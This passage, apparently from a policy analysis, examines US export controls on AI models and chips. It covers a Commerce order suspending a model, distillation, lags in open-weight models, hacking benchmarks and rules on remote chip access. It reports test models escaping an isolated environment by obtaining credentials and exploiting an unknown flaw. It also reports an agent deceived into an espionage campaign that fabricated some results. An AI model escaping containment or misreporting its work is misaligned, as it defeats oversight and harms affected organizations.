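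Commerce's best reply may be that access to Fable may give away some of the technology after all, if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, known as distillation. Harvard Law Review compares it to recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can sometimes do this, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should hardly make an answer one.

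The comparison isn't perfect, since the rule expressly excludes object code and doesn't mention AI models. The rule also covers only releases inside the United States, while sending object code abroad can be an export. But Fable's customers abroad didn't receive object code either.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the general case for the government. She writes that export controls have long covered intangible software and knowledge, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use ability they exist to govern. This is a good argument that Congress could put such models under export control, but a weaker argument that it already has, because existing law regulates exports and releases, and a dangerous product that never leaves the building has been neither exported nor released.

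In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House apparently saw a gap in BIS's authority too, but legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, so the vote doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

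Harvard Law Review also considered whether the government could have used economic sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services for Russia. Sanctions rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials", and these may include a model's answers.

On these arguments, Commerce could probably require a licence before a foreign employee handled the weights, but its legal case for requiring one for every foreign customer was weak. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its service on Fable. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to annul the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and it also raised the point about informational materials. Commerce lifted the order a week later, before any court had decided the question. This gave the government a reason to call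 the case moot, as it had with Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules.

### Off for everyone

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked within hours, because Fable's customers depended on Anthropic for each new answer and the government had to reach only one company. PGP ran without any help from Zimmermann. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, but every copy kept encrypting messages throughout, and would have done so even if he had gone to prison. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to the leading models is a privilege that the governments of the countries making them can withdraw in days.

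The shutdown could not take back the answers people had received between 9 and 12 June, and it would not have affected a stolen copy of the weights.

It was also much less precise than an ordinary export control. An American company might have 500 employees, 20 of them on temporary visas, who all use Fable through the company's own program. Anthropic would see their requests as coming from one customer. To keep serving the other 480, it would need the company to check everyone's immigration status and link each request to a person. A bank could perhaps do that in a few months, but nobody could do it for a worldwide service in one Friday evening.

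The exemption of 26 June avoided the difficulty by approving whole organizations together with their foreign employees. Officials had used similar exceptions in the 1990s, when they let banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies have strong encryption. A list like this is practical if a few hundred organizations need the product. But Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, and hardly any of them would appear on a government list.

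The encryption controls had indirectly limited the software Americans could get, because companies disliked making two versions of a product. The June order left Americans without any version of Fable, although export law gave Commerce no authority over Americans using it in the United States.

The government had reason to know how much power a supplier has over a model that others use remotely. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum on national security had directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Commerce then made Anthropic disable Mythos for allied governments, some of which were already using it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

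### A request to OpenAI

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for AI companies to cooperate with the government before they released powerful models. Federal agencies had until August to set up its process for testing the models' hacking abilities.

The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the same day Mythos was partially released, it released the model to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

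No export order against OpenAI is known, so the limit on GPT-5.6 was formally the company's own choice. But officials had just shut down a competitor's newest product in one evening, and OpenAI could hardly have ignored that when it answered them. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the result as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Such a threat can work even if the legal theory behind it is untested, because a company that expects to win in court may still give way rather than lose its customers while it waits for a judgment.

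### The November rule

BIS took a more conventional route in November 2026 with its rule on the remote use of American chips. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule requires a licence if a data centre will give companies based in, or with parent companies in, China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

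Under this rule, the licence covers a physical chip that crosses a border, and a customer's remote access matters only as the chip's end use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore classes the rule as an end-use control. This meant BIS didn't have to claim that the remote user receives an export, as Lutnick had in June. Lawyers still question how far BIS's authority over data centres extends, but the rule is at least public, applies to every supplier and names the countries it targets.

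Commerce did not withdraw the reasoning in its letter to Anthropic and can apply that reasoning again without publishing anything. Is-informed letters are private, so the public might not learn that another developer had received one unless the company had to switch off a product people were using.

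## By what routes could a controlled AI model spread?

The June order worked because only Anthropic could run Fable 5. But a foreign company could train an equally good model, a thief could copy the weights, and a foreigner could use an American's account once Americans had access again. As far as anyone can measure, rival developers have spread AI capability much more than thieves or middlemen have.

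### Rival models that anyone can download

The basic methods for training a language model are public, as PGP's ciphers were. A company with enough chips, data and skilled staff can train a model without seeing a competitor's weights. If it publishes its own weights, others can run and change the model, and nobody can withdraw it. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

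From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

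This test is generous because Epoch recalculated the scores from randomly resampled results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so whether Kimi had caught up with Gemini depends on which test is used.

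The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched a score that a Claude model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

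These figures show no clear steady trend. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch's average for 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster than closed ones, which would eventually close the gap. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

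### Tests of hacking ability

Governments worry especially about hacking. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released from January to September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. It also used simulated computer networks. One of them, called "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In that network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks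 than tasks.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a preliminary joint assessment of the model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Besides "The Last Ones", they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over the target.

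| Test | Best closed models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% |
| Tasks on which the model could run any code | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 6 or 7 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The 76 percent comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24 percent and reached step 11 on average. CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release.

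An attacker can narrow the gap in the last row by trying again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. The best closed models succeed about that often in a single attempt. Repeated attempts are also cheap, as AISI put the cost of a full network run at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and those on a real network might notice the earlier attempts before one succeeds.

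Retrying helps less with a task that the model can't do at all. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, which suggests a real limit, though the sample is small. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

### What the comparisons leave out

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. A criminal who would have to get round Fable's classifiers therefore gains more from Kimi than the table suggests. The table is a better guide to what a trusted partner with access to Mythos would lose by switching to Kimi.

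Two other problems make the lag look too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading laboratories also don't release all their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

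A single number also can't show how much a model's performance varies between tasks. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes that Kimi K3 often came first in tests of long-running work but only tenth in another index of practical tasks. A company could reasonably consider Kimi either an equal product or a poor one, depending on which of these abilities it needs.

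AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that improved unusually fast at hacking. Later evidence suggests matching them is taking longer than the short tasks implied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index in October, six to seven months behind. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. An earlier Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks, reported by The Decoder, found a lag of about 5.7 months.

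But a model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous, because someone breaking into an ordinary person's computer may not need the best model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

### Open releases can stop

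The open route depends on companies continuing to release their models openly. Meta, whose Llama models started much of the open-weight movement, kept its later Muse Spark model closed. According to @IT, Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest model.

Developers can also leave out the abilities that worry governments most. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the change. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and the model still did better than its predecessor.

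In draft rules the same month, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and restrictions on AI tools that find security flaws. If China adopted these rules and applied them to general models, the main supplier of open weights would also be controlling exports.

Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips as a suitable setup for it. Even a minimal setup needs eight of Nvidia's latest chips. Mozilla describes such a model as open, but says most people who have it can't run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points lower than the best overall, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points lower. Most users will therefore rent a large open model from a cloud company, which can see who its customers are.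 But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for home computers caught up with the frontier within about a year.

### Cheaper to repeat

A model also becomes cheaper to match as training methods improve. Suppose one costs $1 billion to train in December 2026. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a rival can train an equal model for about $333 million after one year and $111 million after two. If it becomes six times as efficient every year, the costs are about $167 million and $28 million. A company that can spend only $100 million would have to wait about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

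Epoch AI's data give a rough check on these rates. By its estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored seven points higher with 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than a sixth as many. That is just under a threefold gain in efficiency per year, and the true gain was larger because DeepSeek's model was better. But a comparison of two models also depends on how careful or wasteful each developer was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about eight times as many operations as a DeepSeek model that matched it three months later, and methods in general don't improve that fast.

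Prices for using AI have fallen much faster than this, which can make models seem easier to build than they are. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Gomes points out that the largest savings come from running finished models. A country that can run someone else's model for almost nothing may still be unable to train one.

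Meanwhile, the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to research cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. If the leader's newest model costs $1 billion, its model from a year ago cost between $286 million and $500 million. With a threefold gain in efficiency, a rival could match that older model today for $95 million to $167 million. The rival could therefore stay a year behind on a tenth to a sixth of the leader's budget. By the same calculation, staying only four months behind would take about half the leader's budget.

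Chinese developers seem to nearly match leading models with much less computation. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the operations used for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, and scored only 1.8 points lower. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and operations are only part of the cost, since developers also pay for staff and failed experiments. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would explain a factor of less than two over that period. The rest could come from better engineering, tuning for benchmarks or training on answers from stronger models.

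By the same estimates, a capable model could easily have escaped the 2025 control on weights. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which that control began. The control exempted open models like Kimi K2.5 anyway, but a closed model built in the same way would also have been far below the threshold.

### Learning from the answers

Companies often use distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. If those answers include the steps the stronger model took, the weaker one can learn the method as well as the result. The dispute is about doing this with a competitor's model without permission.

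Distillation can save a great deal of money. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives an average cost of $2.75 per test task with Fable. At that price, a million completed tasks would cost $2.75 million, less than 0.3 percent of a $1 billion training run. But distillation still requires a capable model to start with, and the student mostly learns what its developer thought to ask about.

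In late July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this. It hinted that it might impose sanctions and ban American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by the end of that week. American developers have complained of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because the law on copyright in AI models is unsettled, but a contract claim is difficult to enforce against a company in Beijing.

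In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly helped Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". The dates support the second point. The public had been able to use Fable for only about 18 days (three in June and the first half of July) before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Training a leading model takes months, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of Kimi K3's training, though older Claude models had been available for longer.

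His impression of the model fits these dates. He judges Kimi closer to the frontier in post-training, when developers teach a model to carry out tasks, than in pre-training, when it learns from a vast amount of general text. He attributes many of its gains to its size, since its 2.8 trillion weights made it the largest open model so far. He also notes that its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the trend for Chinese models. If Fable's answers had been decisive, the score should have been above that trend, although earlier models on the trend may also have learned from American ones.

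Distillation may also help explain why Kimi did so badly on exploits, as The Decoder suggests. One plausible reason is that a student model can't copy answers its teacher refuses to give. Because of Fable's classifiers, a developer collecting its answers would get plenty of ordinary code but few working exploits. A safeguard meant to stop criminals may therefore also slow the spread of the most sensitive abilities to rival models.

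Distillation probably lets developers match a controlled model weeks or months sooner, with more time saved on routine office tasks than on hacking. A more exact estimate would require knowing what Moonshot and other developers trained on, and they have no reason to disclose which data came from other companies' models.

### Stolen weights and departing staff

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once. At 1.56 terabytes, Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Thezvi's guesses about the sizes of the Claude models suggest that a leading closed model would also take up a few terabytes.

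In early 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them online for anyone to download. This is the best-known leak of model weights, and it did not involve a break-in. Meta had given copies to many people, much as the American distributors of PGP had. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and no theft of such weights is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a spy who had a copy would keep quiet about it.

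An incident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that laboratories know how secure their systems are. OpenAI was testing several of its models in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Their account does not suggest that anyone took OpenAI's model weights, but if OpenAI was wrong about its test environment, it could also be wrong about its other systems.

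Insiders are at least as hard to guard against, as the thefts by Trenchant's general manager showed. An AI laboratory has a similar problem, because some employees need access to the weights to train and repair the model.

A state could find the chips to run a stolen model, but a small criminal group might struggle to. Nobody would be improving the stolen copy, so if open models caught up in six months, it would be better than the free alternatives for only about that long. In that time, however, the thief could remove its safeguards, study its design and use it to train other models without anyone noticing.

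Engineers who change employers can take knowledge with them even if they never copy a file. They know which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. This saves the new employer time and money, but the employer still has to find the chips and train the model. In the earlier example, a former employee who knew how to halve the computing needed would reduce the cost of matching a year-old model from $333 million to $167 million. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff movement has contributed to the progress of open models, and its effect would be hard to separate from what engineers learn from published papers.

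### Access through someone else

Foreigners can also use a closed model without obtaining a copy of it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent to spy on about thirty organizations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the group falsely presented the work to the model as a security test, and that the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A few of the attacks succeeded. The model also fabricated some results, so the group had to check its work.

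A user like this can use almost all of the model's capabilities, except those its safeguards block. He loses access as soon as the developer closes the account, as Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in June. The developer can also study what he did. These limits make indirect access much less damaging than theft, although a single campaign can do serious harm before anyone notices it.

Resellers and companies with offices in several countries make such users harder to find, because the model's developer may see only its direct customer. There is no reliable public count of how many people use American models this way, but the business of passing on access is certainly large. One marketplace, OpenRouter, connects software developers to hundreds of models from different companies, and nearly all of that trade is lawful. Reselling also makes distillation easier, since anyone who can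 get enough answers from a model can train another model on them. People get access to chips in similar ways, by smuggling them or renting data centres abroad.

### The wait for a substitute in late 2026

Many customers have already decided that Chinese models are good enough. In May 2026 OpenRouter's customers processed about as much text with models from the top Chinese laboratories as with models from the top American ones. In June their use of the American models grew by two thirds, while their use of the Chinese ones tripled, according to Hindustan Times. These figures would give the Chinese laboratories about 64 percent of the combined total.

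Fable was unavailable for most of that month, and the newspaper reported that unpredictable access to American models was driving some users to Chinese ones. Lower prices and the release of GLM-5.2 must also have contributed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Yet closed models took 96 percent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, so customers were then still paying for something the cheaper ones didn't offer.

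The index that Raschka used allows a rough forecast of when an open model will match the best model on sale. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The top score among closed models had risen by at most 45 points in the previous 177 days. If open models improve at that pace, they will need at least 122 days from Kimi's release to gain 31 points, so one would match Claude Fable 5.2 in early March 2027 at the earliest.

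Taking the other measurements into account as well, the likely waits, counted from the closed model's release, are roughly these:

| What the buyer needs | Time until an equal open model |
|---|---|
| Office work and programming, through a cloud service | 3 to 6 months |
| The best available skill at writing exploits | 6 to 12 months |
| Frontier performance on a home computer | About a year |

These ranges are judgements, and one of them could easily be wrong. The first is the most reliable because several groups using different methods got similar results. The range for exploits is longer than most of the measured lags because the closed models made a large jump in April and Moonshot has begun to hold back hacking ability. The figure for home computers rests mainly on a finding from 2025, and the best models have since grown much larger.

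The waits could also become longer. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) summarizes a report that American limits on computing power could lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or more. Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. If both companies fell that far behind schedule, the wait for ordinary work could approach a year, unless Amazon or another developer filled the gap. A successful theft would nearly eliminate the wait for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief published the file.

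## Where have export controls held, and what made the difference?

Encryption and spyware give a biased picture of export controls, because people notice when a program gets out but seldom hear about a weapon that a country failed to build. The possible delays at Moonshot suggest that at least one control is having some effect. That control applies to physical goods, namely the chips used to train AI models and the machines that make those chips.

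### Why chips are easier to stop than files

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train leading models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A single copy of PGP in Oslo was enough for everybody because software could be copied, but a smuggler must take the same risk again for every chip he gets into China. If officials miss one chip in a hundred, the buyers get one percent of what they wanted.

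In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* notes that the rules were unusual because the United States acted alone, targeted one country and restricted essentially commercial goods.

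BIS has had to change which chips its controls cover several times. The 2022 rule was based partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same computing speed. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed test with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to the chip's size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

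In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and to more foreign-made equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) says the changes were meant to delay China's advanced AI and weaken its chip industry.

The United States has since loosened part of the control. After President Trump announced he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, BIS began in January 2026 to consider licences for that chip and similar ones case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

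### Machines that one company makes

China can also make its own chips, but the best chipmaking machines are even harder to get than the chips. Manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for this. An EUV machine costs well over $100 million, fills dozens of freight containers and needs regular service from ASML. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands also restricted some less advanced equipment, and BIS adjusted its own list, apparently to match theirs.

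SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, works around the problem by using older machines, whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long. It prints fine lines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error, so the factory produces fewer working chips. The method was good enough to make chips for a Huawei phone in 2023.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, which people close to the project thought was realistic by 2030. If they are right, the control will have delayed China by about eleven years, more than twice as long as the encryption controls delayed ordinary web users.

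### How much computing power China has

Nobody outside China has a reliable count of its AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Production has presumably grown since, but in 2025 manufacturing capacity rather than demand limited Huawei's output.

Huawei had also obtained chips from TSMC, the supplier the controls were meant to cut it off from. In 2024 TSMC found that a part it had made for another customer matched one in a Huawei AI processor. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 it removed two of the ways to rebut this presumption for chip designers from China and certain other countries.

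Estimates of smuggling are even rougher. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The $2.5 billion case that prosecutors brought in March 2026 shows that a single scheme can be large. At an assumed $300,000 per eight-chip server, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips. But moving more than 8,000 servers requires warehouses, invoices and front companies, which investigators can find.

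Renting chips abroad may be the largest route around the export controls. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that these chips provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. They provided about a third (the equivalent of some 1.2 million H100s) of the computing power that could train the most advanced models. This share is higher because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. In April, ChinaTalk used an older estimation model and put the rented share of total computing power at more than a third, so all these figures could still change considerably.

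### Why renting was a gap

A Chinese company could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on Nvidia's chips and bring the finished weights home without any chip entering China. The October 2023 rule required a licence if chips in a third country were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly include renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a warning in May 2025 about training models for Chinese customers, but this was not a general ban. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Tolomia, 2026), but that guidance concerned sales, not renting.

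The business meanwhile grew quickly. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. The release of Kimi K3 drew attention to these rentals, and by August 2026 American officials were mapping them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

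### Twelve million units

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 measures rented computing power in total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, BIS in effect takes the number of operations, in trillions, that the chip can do each second and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule's limit of 12 million therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in news reports.

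Suppose a data centre in Portugal wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, so anyone who supplies them knowing about this plan needs a licence. The supplier still needs one if the Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Dublin or a reseller in Dubai, because the rule covers indirect access and applies according to where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If the company splits the order between two data centres that share the work, their TPP is added together.

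If the Portuguese company already has the chips and finds its Chinese customer later, it needs the licence itself. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer even if the company had nothing to do with importing the chips, and American operators of foreign data centres get no exception. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation.

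For data centres that already had such customers, the 90 days to obtain a licence end on 17 February 2027. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS has not said how it will decide these cases or what happens to an operator whose application is still pending on that date. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, such as the next video on a social network.

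BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because of the risk of re-export. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The same document repealed the 2025 control on model weights.

The limit is low by industry standards. WilmerHale points out that the 2025 framework would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, by treating it as a small order. Still, in about seven and a half months, 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could do as many operations as training Kimi K2.5 required. That would be too slow for a company that releases a model every six months, especially since it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

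BIS says its 2023 rule has always covered renting. If so, companies that rented chips to Chinese customers on their lawyers' advice may have broken the law for three years. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS also says the existing rules already applied when a Chinese customer used more than half of a data centre's computing power. This may explain why Nvidia told operators in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 20,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition and still rent 9,000 to Chinese companies, twelve times the new limit.

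Moonshot was reportedly looking for capacity in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, but the rule applies there as well. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent capacity there, though ChinaTalk, which notes the gap, expects BIS to fix it. The bigger uncertainty is whether the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that other departments wrote for it. Critics already accuse Secretary Lutnick of stalling action against diverted chips. ChinaTalk also reports that President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during a scandal over diversion and espionage.

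### Slower AI or faster substitutes?

ChinaTalk estimates that the remote-access rule adds about six months to the American lead. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If Chinese developers lose a third of their best computing power, what remains must grow by half for them to recover. If their computing power doubles every year, that takes log<sub>2</sub> 1.5 = 0.58 years, or seven months. If it triples every year, recovery takes about four and a half months. Both figures hold only if BIS refuses the licences and nobody makes up the loss by smuggling.

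Huang argued in May 2025 that the chip controls had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent and that the controls had pushed Chinese rivals to develop faster. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the mechanism is plausible. Brokat grew in the same way when American browsers came with weak encryption. A Chinese chip designer with no foreign competitor can sell a worse product, learn from its customers and use the revenue to develop the next one.

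Some of that would have happened anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its industrial plan the following year, long before the 2022 controls. The controls probably added customers and urgency to a programme that was already funded.

Chinese developers' behavior is better evidence than either side's predictions. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can only rent or smuggle. Developers with enough equally good chips at home would have little reason to do either. Critics can fairly cite the same finding to show that the controls leak. The evidence suggests that four years of controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting them off.

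The controls have affected China's models less than its chips. Chinese open models were only four to six months behind on most measures in 2026, because their developers got more out of each computing operation and probably learned from American models' answers. Scarcity may have pushed the developers to be efficient, though they also had strong commercial reasons to be. Without the controls, Chinese models might have been level or ahead, but nobody can test this.

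The strongest case for the controls is that China has been slowest to replace the foreign technology it most needed. Designing a good AI chip takes a few years, but building the machines to make it has taken much longer, so the controls on equipment limit how far a protected Chinese chip industry can get. If the United States had restricted only the chips, Huang's argument would be much harder to answer.

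### Missiles, satellites and navigation

In 1987 seven Western states agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of their parts, under the Missile Technology Control Regime. Few countries could then make the guidance systems and engines. Argentina was developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq, but gave it up in the early 1990s under American pressure and after losing access to foreign technology.

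India's experience shows how long export controls can delay a country. Russia agreed in 1991 to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the knowledge to build them. The United States said the deal broke the missile guidelines and imposed sanctions. In 1993 Russia withheld the knowledge but still sold some finished engines, which India could use to launch satellites. India did not successfully fly an engine of its own until January 2014, so the control delayed its ability to make these engines more than it delayed its space programme.

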